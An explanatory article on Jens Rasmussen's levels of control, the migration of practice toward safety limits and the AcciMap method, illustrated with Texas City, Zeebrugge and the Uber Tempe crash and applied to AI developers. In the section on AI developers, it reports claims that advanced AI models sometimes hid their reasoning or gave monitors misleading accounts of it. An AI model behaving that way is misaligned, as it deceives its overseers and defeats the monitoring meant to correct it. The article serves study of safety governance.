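# Rasmussen's Levels of Control and AcciMaps in AI Risk Governance

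## Rasmussen's levels of control, from government to frontline work

Rasmussen's levels of control are a model of how a society keeps a hazardous activity safe. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen set it out in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), a paper about chemical plants, ships and power stations. He ranked everyone whose decisions affect a hazard, from legislators at the top to the people who handle the equipment at the bottom. He argued that safety depends on the instructions passed down through the levels and the information passed back up. Safety scientists call the whole arrangement of people, organisations, rules and technology a sociotechnical system. People who work on AI are drawn to the model because developers change AI systems within months, while the legislators and regulators responsible for overseeing them take years to act.

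Rasmussen (1926–2018) worked for more than thirty years at Risø, Denmark's national laboratory for nuclear research. He joined in 1956 and ran its electronics department from 1962 to 1987, according to Rouse, Sheridan and Pejtersen in *Memorial Tributes*. His group began by designing control and safety systems for hazardous plants. *The Human as a System Component in Nuclear Installations* (Kant, 2016) describes how nuclear engineers of the 1960s treated reliability as a purely technical matter. But when Rasmussen compared his group's designs with accident records, the operator's role kept coming up. In 1976 he and a colleague called the human element "the imp of the system" because operators were inventive enough to handle faults that no designer had foreseen, and that inventiveness also made them impossible to predict. He went on to study the people who prepare operators' work, then managers,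 and finally law, since regulation is one way a society influences what managers care about. *Reflecting on Jens Rasmussen's legacy* (Le Coze, 2015) credits him with many of the basic assumptions about accidents that safety scientists still hold.

Rasmussen began his 1997 paper by observing that severe accidents kept happening despite engineers' great efforts to make designs safer. He suspected that existing accident models suited a more stable world. Technology was now changing faster than management did, plants had grown larger, computers and transport links spread the effects of a single decision widely, and competition drew managers' attention to short-term finances.

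### The six levels

The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery shows how the levels work. On 23 March, operators restarted a distillation tower after maintenance and pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours without letting any out. The liquid overflowed into a 1950s disposal system whose stack was open to the air, and the vapour exploded. The explosion killed fifteen contractors in and around nearby trailers and injured another 180 people. In its *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) traced the causes from the control room up to BP's leadership in London and the federal regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The CSB used timelines and a logic tree rather than Rasmussen's diagram, but the people and organisations it examined fit easily into his six levels.

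| Level | At Texas City | What passes down | What comes back from below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Congress | Laws | Safety reviews, accident analyses |
| Regulators and associations | OSHA, the American Petroleum Institute, the steelworkers' union | Regulations | Incident reports |
| Company | BP's board and executives | Company policy | Operations reviews |
| Management | Refinery managers | Plans | Logs and work reports |
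| Staff | Operators and their supervisors | Actions | Observations and data |
| Work | The startup of the tower | Direct effects on the hazardous process | The physical response of the process |

Public opinion influences government from outside the hierarchy. Rasmussen's figure includes the word "judgment" at each level where people make decisions, and this matters as much as the arrows between the levels. Legislators rank competing goals, since a society wants safety but also employment and a healthy trade balance. Regulators, trade associations and unions turn the law into rules for certain kinds of workplace. A company must then work out what those rules mean for its own equipment, and its managers and staff add more local detail. Rasmussen calls all of them controllers because none of them simply passes on orders.

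Rasmussen also lists outside pressures on these levels, from top to bottom: shifts in politics and public awareness, market conditions and financial pressure, changes in workers' competence and education, and rapid technological change. BP, for example, set targets to cut budgets by 25 percent in 1999 and another 25 percent in 2005. The refinery's central training department shrank from 28 people to eight. The unit's equipment and purpose also changed, and managers failed to keep its startup procedure up to date.

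### Separate disciplines and the search for errors

Different academic disciplines study different levels. Lawyers and political scientists study the top, economists and sociologists the organisations in the middle, psychologists the operators, and engineers the equipment. Rasmussen complained that researchers at the upper levels compare many organisations through surveys and statistics without examining closely what any of them does. Management is then treated as a profession that a person can practise equally well in a hospital or a bank. He recalled that after a Scandinavian ferry accident, a marine safety official warned on television that safety at sea might decline because banks and investors were taking over the running of ships from shipping professionals.

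Rasmussen thought that adding up the results of separate disciplines would not help, because the levels react to one another. His group had often seen people adapt to a local safety improvement in ways that cancelled it. He wanted researchers to work vertically, following one type of hazard through every level. This approach rules out a general theory of risk management for all industries, and Rasmussen admitted that universities were badly suited to it because they reward single-author papers in a discipline's own journals.

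He was just as sceptical of investigations that end in "human error". Accident reviews often named it as a determining factor in 70 to 80 percent of cases, which he found unsurprising. In practice people never follow rules to the letter, so an investigator who looks for a broken rule after an accident will find one. The person who writes an instruction usually has one task in mind, while the worker juggles several and must choose methods and timing that the writer could not foresee. Civil servants can stage a strike just by following their rules exactly, and even nuclear operators modify their instructions, often sensibly given their workload.

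Texas City fits this argument closely. Under the written procedure, operators had to fill the tower until its level gauge read 50 percent, about six and a half feet of liquid. CSB reviewed computer records of the unit's last 19 startups, including the fatal one, and found that operators had filled the tower beyond the gauge's range in 15 of them. They did so because too little liquid could damage a furnace, and their habits suggest that they did not know the danger of too much. BP argued after the explosion that following the procedures would have prevented it. That may well be correct, but it does not explain why the same deviation had been routine for five years or why managers had neither investigated it nor changed the rule.

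Rasmussen accepted that in some work, such as manufacturing nuclear weapons, the technology dictates nearly every step. He noted that comparing workers' actions there with a prescribed sequence had proved useful. For other kinds of work, he wanted an account of the pressures and limits that shape ordinary behaviour, including how normal practice gradually migrates toward danger.

### Control with feedback

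For a replacement, Rasmussen went back to control engineering. In open-loop control, a planner works everything out beforehand, while in closed-loop control, someone or something keeps measuring the result and correcting the action. *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (Rasmussen and Svedung, 2000) explains the difference with two weapons. A gunner firing an artillery shell has to calculate the distance, the wind and the target's movement in advance, and the shell will miss if anything changes after it is fired. A homing missile tracks its target and steers, so its planner doesn't have to predict every disturbance. The planner still has to know the missile's range, top speed and ability to turn, because feedback helps only within those limits.

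Risk management aims to keep work inside the boundary of acceptable performance, the limit beyond which people may lose control of the hazard. Controllers have to compare the actual state of the work with that boundary and act on the difference. Managers at Texas City certified the startup procedures every year as up to date and complete, which is much closer to control without feedback.

Rasmussen wrote that "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel." Sixteen minutes before the explosion, the tower's gauge read 78 percent, equivalent to about 7.9 feet of liquid, when the real level was 158 feet. A separate high-level alarm had failed to sound. BP treated the refinery's low rate of personal injuries as a sign of safety, although injuries from slips and falls reveal little about the chance of an explosion. OSHA relied on the same misleading measure when it concentrated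 its inspections on sites with high injury rates.

### What Rasmussen asks of every controller

An analyst using this approach starts with one hazard and identifies the people whose decisions could create the conditions for an accident, whether or not they break any rule. The AcciMap, Rasmussen's diagram of an accident's causes, helps the analyst find them. The analyst then works through a set of questions for each person.

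Decision makers at each level need objectives they can act on, for safety as well as production. Executives state aims in general terms, which the people below them must interpret, often using unwritten criteria. At Texas City, the safety goals and rewards concerned workers' personal safety, which gave an operator little guidance on filling a tower.

Do they receive information about the actual state of the work, and can they compare it with those objectives? Besides the faulty gauge, the control-room operator had a screen that showed the liquid leaving the unit but not the liquid entering it, so he could not see at a glance that the two were out of balance.

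Capability and competence come next. They cover whether controllers understand the hazard, know which actions affect it and can predict the response. Rasmussen included both practical know-how and formal knowledge. He added that people need to know what their colleagues know to judge what to tell them. The night crew at Texas City left the day crew a logbook entry reading "Packed raff with raff", meaning that they had filled the equipment with raffinate, the liquid it processes. The entry did not show which startup steps remained.

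Finally, he asks about commitment, meaning whether managers will pay to maintain defences and whether daily work prompts people to think about risk. In 2002, BP engineers proposed connecting the open stack to a flare, which burns off escaping vapour, but the company chose a cheaper option. Rasmussen and Svedung later split this question into awareness and priorities. The split is useful because information can help a manager who does not know of a danger, but a manager who knows and declines to spend money needs a different remedy.

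### Slow rules and general duties

Even when feedback arrives in time, the response can be late. Rasmussen observed that technology changes fastest, management structures more slowly, and law and regulation slowest. He estimated that US regulators typically need 6 to 10 years to develop adequate prescriptive rules, which specify the means of achieving safety. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) later found, in *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), that OSHA had taken more than seven years on average to issue a standard between 1981 and 2010. Rasmussen's estimate is therefore fair for the typical case, but individual standards took from 15 months to 19 years. Experts and officials attributed the delays to procedural requirements, shifting priorities and strict review by the courts.

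The aftermath of Texas City shows how lags differ between levels. By March 2008 the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, had written a trailer placement standard that satisfied CSB. Its standard on safety indicators followed in April 2010, and its revised guidance on open stacks in January 2014. In 2007 CSB also asked OSHA to make companies review the safety effects of mergers, staff changes and budget cuts. In *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, published in March 2025, CSB listed this as the only one of its 26 recommendations still open and rated OSHA's response unacceptable. Drafting time can hardly account for eighteen years, so a lag at the regulator's level may partly reflect priorities.

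Legislators can avoid some of the delay by setting the goal and leaving the means to companies. Rasmussen's example is the "general duty clause" in US law, which requires every employer to provide a workplace free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm. He presents the clause as a response to rapid technological change, although it dates from the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. In his terms, it closes the loop, with government setting the target and people who know the equipment writing the detailed rules. Safety becomes one criterion in everyday operating decisions, and the separate safety department loses its purpose.

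When a law sets a general duty without specifying how to meet it, the regulator has to specify the means case by case, which makes the duty harder to enforce. According to *OSHA's General Duty Clause*, in the magazine *Safety+Health*, OSHA can issue a general duty citation only if it proves that the employer exposed workers to a hazard, that the hazard was recognised, that it was likely to cause death or serious harm, and that a feasible remedy existed. *A Guide to OSHA's General Duty Clause*, from the Laborers' Health and Safety Fund of North America, puts such citations at fewer than 1,000 a year, compared with more than 61,000 for violations of specific standards. These counts don't measure how many employers take more care because the clause exists, but they suggest that inspectors find specific rules much easier to use. In *Americold Logistics*, a case before the Occupational Safety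 and Health Review Commission over an incident in 2023, OSHA lost partly because it had described some proposed remedies only as results and others too vaguely for anyone to judge their feasibility.

Governments usually reinforce general duties by making companies document their compliance and disclose the documents to regulators, local officials and workers. This works only if the documents are true. The CSB found that staff at Texas City checked off safety requirements that they had not met.

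### Vertical integration

Rasmussen wrote of "vertical interaction" among the levels, which later researchers call vertical integration. Goode, Read and colleagues (2016), in *Designing System Reforms*, define it as a two-way process in which practice at the lower levels reflects decisions made above, and information from the lower levels informs those decisions. One prediction they draw from Rasmussen's framework is that accidents can result from a lack of this integration, not only from deficiencies at any one level. They trace the lack to missing feedback, which leaves people unable to see how their decisions combine with those made elsewhere.

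The startup records at Texas City support the prediction about missing feedback. Managers had access to the computer data, yet engineers and supervisors said they were unaware of the deviations. Other information did reach managers, including numerous surveys, studies and audits that identified deep-seated safety problems at the refinery. CSB described the typical response of BP's managers as "too little, too late". Better reporting alone would not have fixed that response. A lack of commitment, which Rasmussen also asks about, explains it better than missing feedback does.

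## How competition and workload move practice toward the limits of safety

Managers who know about a danger but decline to pay for a remedy are often under pressure themselves. In his 1997 paper, Rasmussen argued that such pressure acts on everyone at work and gradually moves normal practice toward the boundary of acceptable performance. He called this movement migration, and it can happen without anyone wanting to take a risk.

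### Three boundaries and two pressures

Rasmussen drew the possible ways of doing a job as a space enclosed by three boundaries. The company fails if the work crosses the first boundary, because it costs too much. The staff will not accept the workload beyond the second. The third is the boundary of acceptable performance. People can choose among many methods inside the space.

Managers' push for efficiency moves practice away from economic failure, and workers' search for ways to save effort moves it away from overload. Rasmussen called these pressures gradients because, like a slope, they make one direction easier than the others. Both move practice toward the boundary of acceptable performance.

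Practice also varies from day to day as conditions change and people try things out. Rasmussen compared these variations to Brownian movement, the random motion of molecules in a gas. They would largely cancel out without pressure to save money and effort, but under that pressure the changes that save either tend to stay, and the usual way of working moves gradually toward the safety boundary. An ordinary variation can then carry the work across the boundary, and an accident may follow if the crossing is irreversible.

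Rasmussen's diagram shows one pressure in the opposite direction, from campaigns for a "safety culture". These campaigns lead people to see the safety boundary as closer than it is, which leaves a margin for error.

### How layers of protection hide the movement

Migration is more dangerous because people usually can't tell how close they are to the boundary. Engineers usually protect hazardous systems by defence in depth, meaning several safeguards that must all fail before a major accident can happen. When someone breaches one safeguard, the others still hold, so nothing visible happens and the shortcut looks safe. Rasmussen expected safeguards to decay in this way wherever pressure to cut costs dominates. Each person's safe limit then depends on what other people have done. A worker can skip a check harmlessly for years, until a colleague in another department drops the check that was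 catching the mistakes.

Rasmussen's example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a British ferry that capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. His causal diagram starts with decisions made well before that voyage about the ship's design, harbours, cargo, passengers, schedule and operation. The shipyard had added heavy equipment, truck companies routinely brought excess loads, and passenger managers allowed excess numbers, all of which affected the ship's stability. Operations managers transferred the ship to Zeebrugge, where the berth differed from the one at Calais, and the docking procedure changed. Time pressure, standing orders and the crew's working patterns encouraged unsafe shortcuts.

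An investigator can see afterwards how these decisions combined, but the people who made them had little chance of seeing this because they worked in separate departments and were each trying to keep costs down. Leaving the doors open was more dangerous on a less stable ship, but the crew had not decided how the shipyard would modify the ship or how many tickets to sell.

The diagram is better evidence of this interaction than of migration. It contains no dates and no measure of practice over time, so it can't show whether the company's habits were getting worse or had been dangerous from the start. Rasmussen cites court reports on Zeebrugge and on the disasters at Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl to support his stronger claim that organisations had migrated toward accidents under competitive pressure. Because all these cases ended badly, a researcher would also need to study companies that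 faced the pressure and had no accident to know how much it mattered.

### Wider margins, campaigns or visible boundaries

One remedy is to widen the safety margin with better equipment. Rasmussen doubted that the benefit would last, because people adapt to the wider margin. Studies had found that drivers compensated for anti-lock brakes, and that people adapted similarly after planners introduced separate bicycle paths. He warned that an improvement can make things worse if it leaves people less room to recover once they start to lose control.

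Safety campaigns push against the gradients directly, and Rasmussen credited such efforts with much of industry's existing safety. But a campaign has to last as long as the pressure it opposes, and he thought industries with good safety records would gain little more from campaigns.

Rasmussen preferred to identify the boundary explicitly, make it visible to the people doing the work and let them practise handling situations near it. He expected this to help production too, because a company that knows where the limit lies can work fairly close to it, whereas a large margin that nobody understands will probably erode unpredictably. The proposal is attractive, but it mainly helps people who would stay inside the boundary if they could see it, and the managers at Texas City already had plenty of warnings.

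### Testing the argument

The migration argument has three premises: people have some freedom in how they work, the pressures to save money and effort outweigh the pressure for safety, and breaching a single safeguard gives no warning. If all three hold, practice will drift until some ordinary variation causes an accident.

The freedom is easy to accept, but the balance of pressures is much less certain. Rasmussen himself said only that migration was "very likely" under strong gradients. Texas City fits the premise imperfectly because operators overfilled the tower to protect a furnace rather than to save effort. The count of overfilled startups also doesn't show whether overfilling was becoming more common.

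A breached safeguard may have no visible effect to warn people but still leave a trace that someone could check, as it did in the refinery's computer records. This makes migration easier to detect than one might expect from the model, provided that someone is assigned to look for such traces.

The hazard determines whether anyone can know the boundary before an accident. A company can count past cases of common injuries, and designers learn about fires and train collisions from the latest disaster. Neither method is acceptable for a nuclear meltdown, so analysts predict how safeguards could fail and state the conditions under which the plant is safe. Staff can then check each safeguard against those conditions. Rasmussen thought this worked for tightly structured plants with technical defences, but he admitted that finding the boundary for less structured work was "still a research issue".

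*Going Solid*, Cook and Rasmussen's (2005) paper on patient safety, describes a marginal boundary, an organisation's estimate of where danger begins, which is set in front of the real boundary. Crossing the marginal boundary without an accident counts as a near miss. People may then pull back, or they may conclude that the new position is acceptable and move the marginal boundary closer to the real one.

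Morrison and Wears built a computer simulation of this mechanism in 2021. As Nizar, Nakamura and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Dynamic Safety Modelling for Ship Management Performance*, the simulation merged the economic and workload boundaries into one and let both this boundary and the safety margin shift with experience. A period without accidents relaxes the margin, which weakens the pressure for safety, and raises expectations of efficiency, which strengthens the pressure against safety. Both effects are self-reinforcing, so a good record can make it easier to move closer to danger. Rasmussen's original diagram did not include this feedback.

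Nizar and colleagues also treated workload separately and applied the model to shipping, where managers on shore may not know what shortcuts a crew takes at sea. They ran each version 100 times. Over ten simulated years, ships averaged 8.56 accidents when managers could not see the crew's shortcuts and 4.99 when they could. These values are invented and have no units, so the accident counts are not evidence about real ships. The simulation does show that the mechanism is coherent, because drift follows if organisations respond to experience in this way.

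A harder objection is that the model can explain any outcome. After an accident, an analyst can say that practice migrated to the boundary. If no accident happens, the analyst can say that practice hasn't reached the boundary yet or that a safety campaign held it back. To test the model, someone has to choose a measure and a limit in advance and then watch which way the measure moves. Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems*, points out that the original diagram specifies no variables, units or measurable boundaries, and proposes some for software.

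His example is the retry. When one program's request to another fails, it can try again, which often rescues the request but adds work for the whole system. If F is the number of first attempts and R the number of repeats, the retry share is r = R / (F + R). An engineer sets a limit ρ, and the remaining margin is m = ρ − r. Any change in the margin is therefore the change in the limit minus the change in the retry share:

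Δm = Δρ − Δr

A margin can shrink because practice has moved or because someone has tightened the rule, and the two are easy to confuse. In a test, two runs each reached 100 first attempts and 20 repeats, so repeats made up 16.67 percent of attempts, against a limit of 50 percent. The share had fallen to that level in one run and risen to it in the other. A snapshot would have missed the direction of change, which matters most for migration.

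In Krasnovsky's study, the limits were administrative settings and the faults were scripted, and he has not validated the method as a forecast. The study makes drift measurable in one narrow setting, but because it leaves out organisational pressure, it can't test Rasmussen's central claim that pressure to save money and effort causes the drift. A fair test would follow many organisations under different degrees of pressure. If those under the heaviest pressure moved no closer to their limits than the others, the result would cast serious doubt on Rasmussen's model.

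### Migration at AI developers

The model applies easily to a company that develops AI. Economic failure might mean losing customers or investors to a rival, and overload might mean that safety staff have more tests to run before a launch than they can finish. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) takes the idea from Rasmussen and the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, and uses it to argue that someone must keep checking an AI system after its designers have finished.

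Dobbe recommends audits, accident investigations and reporting systems, but sees difficulties with each: people may behave differently when they expect an audit, investigators tend to look for a single root cause, and staff may stay silent if they fear a report will count against them. The measures are sensible whether or not migration is common. But Dobbe calls migration "predictable", which is stronger than Rasmussen's "very likely", and he offers no data on drift at AI developers. His clearest case of competitive pressure is the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing wanted to fit new engines to an old design and bypassed checks on how they would affect the automatic controls, and two aircraft crashed.

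Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) came closer to testing rivalry in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026. They recruited people online and matched them in pairs, with each person playing a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which advanced them one step, or unsafe development, which advanced them one and a half steps and paid more. After five rounds, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2.

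A winner who had taken risks could lose everything. The chance was the share of rounds played unsafely multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Even with the 90 percent maximum, a little risk was very profitable. Suppose a game lasts nine rounds and one player always chooses safe. A rival who makes a single unsafe choice wins outright, has a 10 percent chance of losing everything, and can expect to earn about 99 units. If both stay safe, each earns 59.

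The main analysis covered 338 participants and 2,888 decisions. Participants chose unsafe development 64.0 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 55.8 percent when it was 60 percent, and 56.4 percent when it was 90 percent. The researchers had predicted that people would choose more safely at 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that their general taste for risk would affect their choices, but neither prediction held. The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing earlier results.

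Participants were more likely to choose unsafe if their rival had just done so, with odds about 1.8 to 2.4 times higher depending on the statistical model. The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. Players who were further behind chose unsafe more often when both players had just played safe, but this was statistically significant only in a model that also included first-round choices, and then barely (p = 0.048). After a participant's own unsafe choice, the estimated association was reversed. These patterns all come from exploratory analyses, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against interpreting them as causal.

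Every pair competed under the same rules, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without a rival. It also put only the player's own earnings at risk, whereas an AI accident could harm many others. It does cast doubt on Rasmussen's favourite remedy. Participants could see their accumulated risk on the screen and still chose unsafe development more than half the time, so making danger visible may do little to deter people when a small lead wins the whole prize.

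Evidence from inside the companies is mixed. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources for the news site Axios and reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some feared executives would put profit first. Researchers also said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave monitors a misleading version of it. If so, AI developers may struggle to make the boundary visible at all, because the models they are measuring can distort the results.

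The same article contains signs of restraint. OpenAI said that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security. That delay is stronger evidence of restraint than the promises, because the company had already given up time for security. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also endorsed his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. Shared limits would weaken the pressure from rivals that a company still faces when it slows down alone.

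Migration at AI companies is therefore inferred from their incentives, from other industries and from a short game. The employees' fears are about what executives might do, and neither those fears nor the companies' promises show which way practice has moved. Records from successive model releases could show this if they covered how long safety testing lasted, how many planned tests staff skipped and how often managers granted exceptions, and if those figures were compared with limits the company had set beforehand.

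## AcciMaps: tracing an accident's causes across the levels

An AcciMap starts from an accident and traces its causes up through the levels of control. It is meant to keep an investigation from ending at the last person who made a mistake. Wong and Pawlicki (2025) note in *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* that it is not uncommon for hospital reviews to end there, which weakens the resulting safety measures.

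### A tanker truck and a reservoir

Rasmussen introduced the AcciMap in 1997, illustrated with an accident in which a tanker truck ended up in a ditch, its tank ruptured and oil spilled into a drinking-water supply. His diagram shows the snow, the narrow path, the truck's speed and another truck blocking the road. It also includes the haulage company's schedules and staffing, the rules for transporting dangerous goods, national transport policy and a budget.

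The boxes suggest how a budget can help cause a spill. Too little money for road maintenance can leave only a narrow track through the snow, where a driver who meets another truck has little room to avoid the ditch. Road planners also matter because they influence whether trucks with dangerous cargo have to use a difficult road. A truck can leave the road without spilling anything, but here there was a boulder at the roadside and the tank failed, so the map includes the supplier's design practice and the regulations on tank design.

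The rows of this map differ slightly from Rasmussen's general hierarchy. Local government has its own row, and a single row for company planning replaces the separate company and management levels. The second-lowest row holds physical events and people's actions, and the lowest holds equipment and surroundings.

Many of the boxes describe people doing their ordinary jobs. Rasmussen drew a second version that enlarged two of them, a regional planner and a transport scheduler, each with their own goals and measures of success. As with the Zeebrugge ferry, he blamed the accident on the combined side effects of decisions made in jobs like these. He also thought that if someone had prevented the event that set off an accident, another would very likely have set it off later, so removing one cause near the bottom of the map may only postpone the accident.

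### How to build the map

Stanton (2019) begins with an Actor Map in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, a guide for the RAC Foundation, a British charity that studies motoring. The analyst lists everyone and everything that may have influenced the accident and places each on a level. Rasmussen's 1997 paper has a similar drawing for shipping, showing legislators, insurers, shipowners, shipyards and captains, and twelve numbered problems within and between these groups. One is that classification societies, which set and check standards for ships, gave designers too little information.

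The analyst then asks what each actor did, or failed to do, that affected the accident. The analyst puts each answer in a box on the appropriate level and draws arrows between the boxes to show which factors contributed to which. To test an arrow, the analyst can ask whether the later event would still have happened without the earlier one. Finally, the analyst looks for changes at every level that could prevent a similar accident.

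Arrows can also run upwards. In an example from Wong and Pawlicki, a frontline worker acts unsafely partly because managers wrote a flawed procedure, and the procedure stayed flawed partly because workers had not reported earlier problems.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test an automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

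The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing. Its designers had also not programmed it to treat crossing away from a crosswalk as a pedestrian's likely goal.

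The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do to prevent violent braking after false alarms. By then the car could no longer avoid Herzberg, and the design did not allow maximum braking just to make a collision less severe. Uber relied on the operator instead. She was streaming a television show on her phone and had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond.

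Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to make notes. It then introduced a tablet that made note-taking easier, and it cut the crew to one person, which let it run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The testing division had no safety department. Its head of operations also served as safety manager but had no background in safety management.

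Stanton, Salmon and colleagues mapped the crash in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, a research paper with the same title and case study as the RAC Foundation guide. They did this before the NTSB had finished its investigation, working from its short preliminary report and news coverage. Their version has eight levels because it adds national and international bodies at the top. The Actor Map has 19 entries and the AcciMap has 39 decisions, actions and events, from which they drew 21 possible recommendations.

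| Level | Actors | Examples of factors | Examples of recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| International influences | International Organization for Standardization | No technical standard | Write standards for automation and road tests |
| National committees | Society of Automotive Engineers | No technical standards | Write national standards |
| Federal and state government | US, California and Arizona governments | Arizona's governor encourages testing | Require permits for road tests |
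| Regulators and associations | California and Arizona regulators | California revokes Uber's vehicle registrations | Enforce the permits |
| Company management and local government | Uber, Volvo, city planners | Uber moves its tests to Arizona | Analyse the operator's workload; fence off medians |
| Technical and operational management | Uber's engineers | Engineers disable Volvo's safety system; one operator works an eight-hour shift | Leave safety systems on; use two drivers |
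| Driving processes | Operator, pedestrian | Operator watches a show; pedestrian crosses away from the crosswalk | Keep one driver's eyes on the road at all times |
| Equipment and environment | Car, bicycle, road, junction, median, signs | A brick path on the median resembles a walkway | Put phones in the glovebox |

The longest chain begins with California requiring a permit for testing and Uber arguing that it did not need one because a driver was in the car. California revoked the cars' registrations, Arizona's governor encouraged Uber to test in his state, and Uber moved its programme there, where it did not have to submit an application. Another chain begins with engineers disabling Volvo's automatic emergency braking, so that system could not respond to Herzberg.

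The design of the operator's job forms a third chain. Working alone, she had to watch the road, judge the car's performance and make notes on a tablet. These duties gave any operator a reason to look away, although the NTSB found that she was not using the tablet just before the crash.

The NTSB's final report contradicts parts of the map. Stanton and colleagues believed the road had no lighting and recommended better lighting, but investigators found that the streetlights lit Herzberg's path well enough for an attentive operator to see her. The map includes the location of a homeless shelter because Stanton and colleagues thought Herzberg was walking there, but the NTSB could not establish what she had been doing that day or how she had reached the median.

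They also wrote that the engineers had disabled Volvo's braking to avoid an erratic ride. According to the NTSB, the engineers disabled it because Volvo's radar and Uber's might interfere with each other. The difference affects the remedy, because interference can be fixed by changing the frequency of Uber's radars, as Uber later did. An early AcciMap can be useful, but someone has to revise it when better evidence becomes available.

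### What the investigators recommended

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, Arizona's insufficient oversight, and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Yet it addressed none of its six recommendations to operators or pedestrians.

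NTSB addressed two recommendations to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, asking it to require safety reports from companies that test automated vehicles and to evaluate those reports. It addressed two more to Arizona, asking the state to make companies apply before testing and to have experts review the applications. It also asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to encourage other states to do the same, and asked Uber to finish setting up its safety management system.

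Investigators can therefore trace causes to the upper levels without drawing an AcciMap. But drawing one makes this search routine and puts the links on one page, where a critic can challenge each of them. Unlike the NTSB report, an AcciMap gives a missing international standard and a disabled braking system a box each without showing which mattered more.

Organizations at different levels responded at different speeds. The city replaced the brick path with rocks. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two people in each car, live monitoring of the driver's attention and Volvo's emergency braking switched on. It had also created a new safety department. Arizona had suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash, but in November 2019 it still allowed other companies to test the way Uber had.

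### Eight methods compared

Stanton and colleagues wanted a method that a proposed British road crash investigation body could use. They analysed the Tempe crash with eight methods and rated each on four sets of criteria: the levels it covers, its fit with seven principles of accident causation, its methodological quality and its practicality. The table gives some of the results. STAMP-CAST is the accident analysis method based on STAMP, Nancy Leveson's model of control and feedback.

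| Method | What it shows | Levels covered (of 6) | Principles covered (of 7) | Evidence of reliability | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | Causes linked across levels | 6 | 6 | Medium | Low |
| STAMP-CAST | Failures of control and feedback | 6 | 5 | Not rated | High |
| EAST-BL | Breaks in networks of tasks, people and information | 5 | 5 | Not rated | Medium |
| Fault tree | Combinations of faults behind one event | 4 | 5 | High | Medium |
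| HFACS | Human and organisational failures in fixed categories | 4 | 5 | Medium | Medium |
| STEP | A timeline of each actor's actions | 4 | 5 | Not rated | Medium |
| FRAM | Ordinary variations that combine dangerously | 4 | 3 | Not rated | High |
| Bow-tie | Causes and consequences of a hazardous event | 3 | 4 | Not rated | Medium |

They recommended AcciMap because it did best overall. It tied with STAMP-CAST on levels and with fault trees on methodological quality, and it led on the principles and on practicality. An analyst needs little training and only pen and paper to use it.

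The ratings are expert judgements. Stanton attributes them to three human-factors specialists, and according to the research paper, its authors made the practical ratings themselves after trying the methods. Two of the four sets of criteria come from Rasmussen's own framework, which gives AcciMap an advantage. Stanton and colleagues acknowledge this for the seven principles. However, Stanton did not simply choose his own method, since he helped to invent EAST-BL. AcciMap also came first on practicality, where the criteria do not come from Rasmussen.

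Fault trees scored higher than AcciMap for evidence of reliability, validity and practical impact. AcciMap failed to cover one principle, migration, which Rasmussen's Zeebrugge diagram could not show either. Stanton and colleagues suggest combining AcciMap with causal loop diagrams, which show how changes reinforce or counteract each other. The comparison provides reasonable support for using AcciMap to look quickly at every level, but it does not establish that analysts who use it identify the right causes.

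### Thin evidence, hindsight and disagreement

Evidence is usually scarcest at the top of the map. Stanton and colleagues acknowledge that road crash data come mainly from the two lowest levels, and call for collecting more data at the higher ones. An analyst can use an empty row as a prompt to look for evidence there.

But an analyst can easily fill the row if an absence counts as a cause. The two highest levels of the Tempe map consist of missing standards, and one could list any number of other things that nobody had written. To justify such a box, the analyst has to show that the missing item would probably have changed what happened. The case is stronger for permits than for standards, because California had a permit system and Uber left after a dispute over it. Even so, the NTSB noted that no comprehensive study had measured how well state testing rules worked.

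Hindsight is a harder problem because it can make an accident seem more predictable than it was. The NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote of the crash that "the sequence of events was predictable except for the exact time and place." But Uber's cars had travelled the route about 50,000 times, and an AcciMap includes none of the trips that ended safely. Wong and Pawlicki reply that studying the context of each decision helps to prevent hindsight bias, because the analyst has to ask what people knew and what pressures they faced.

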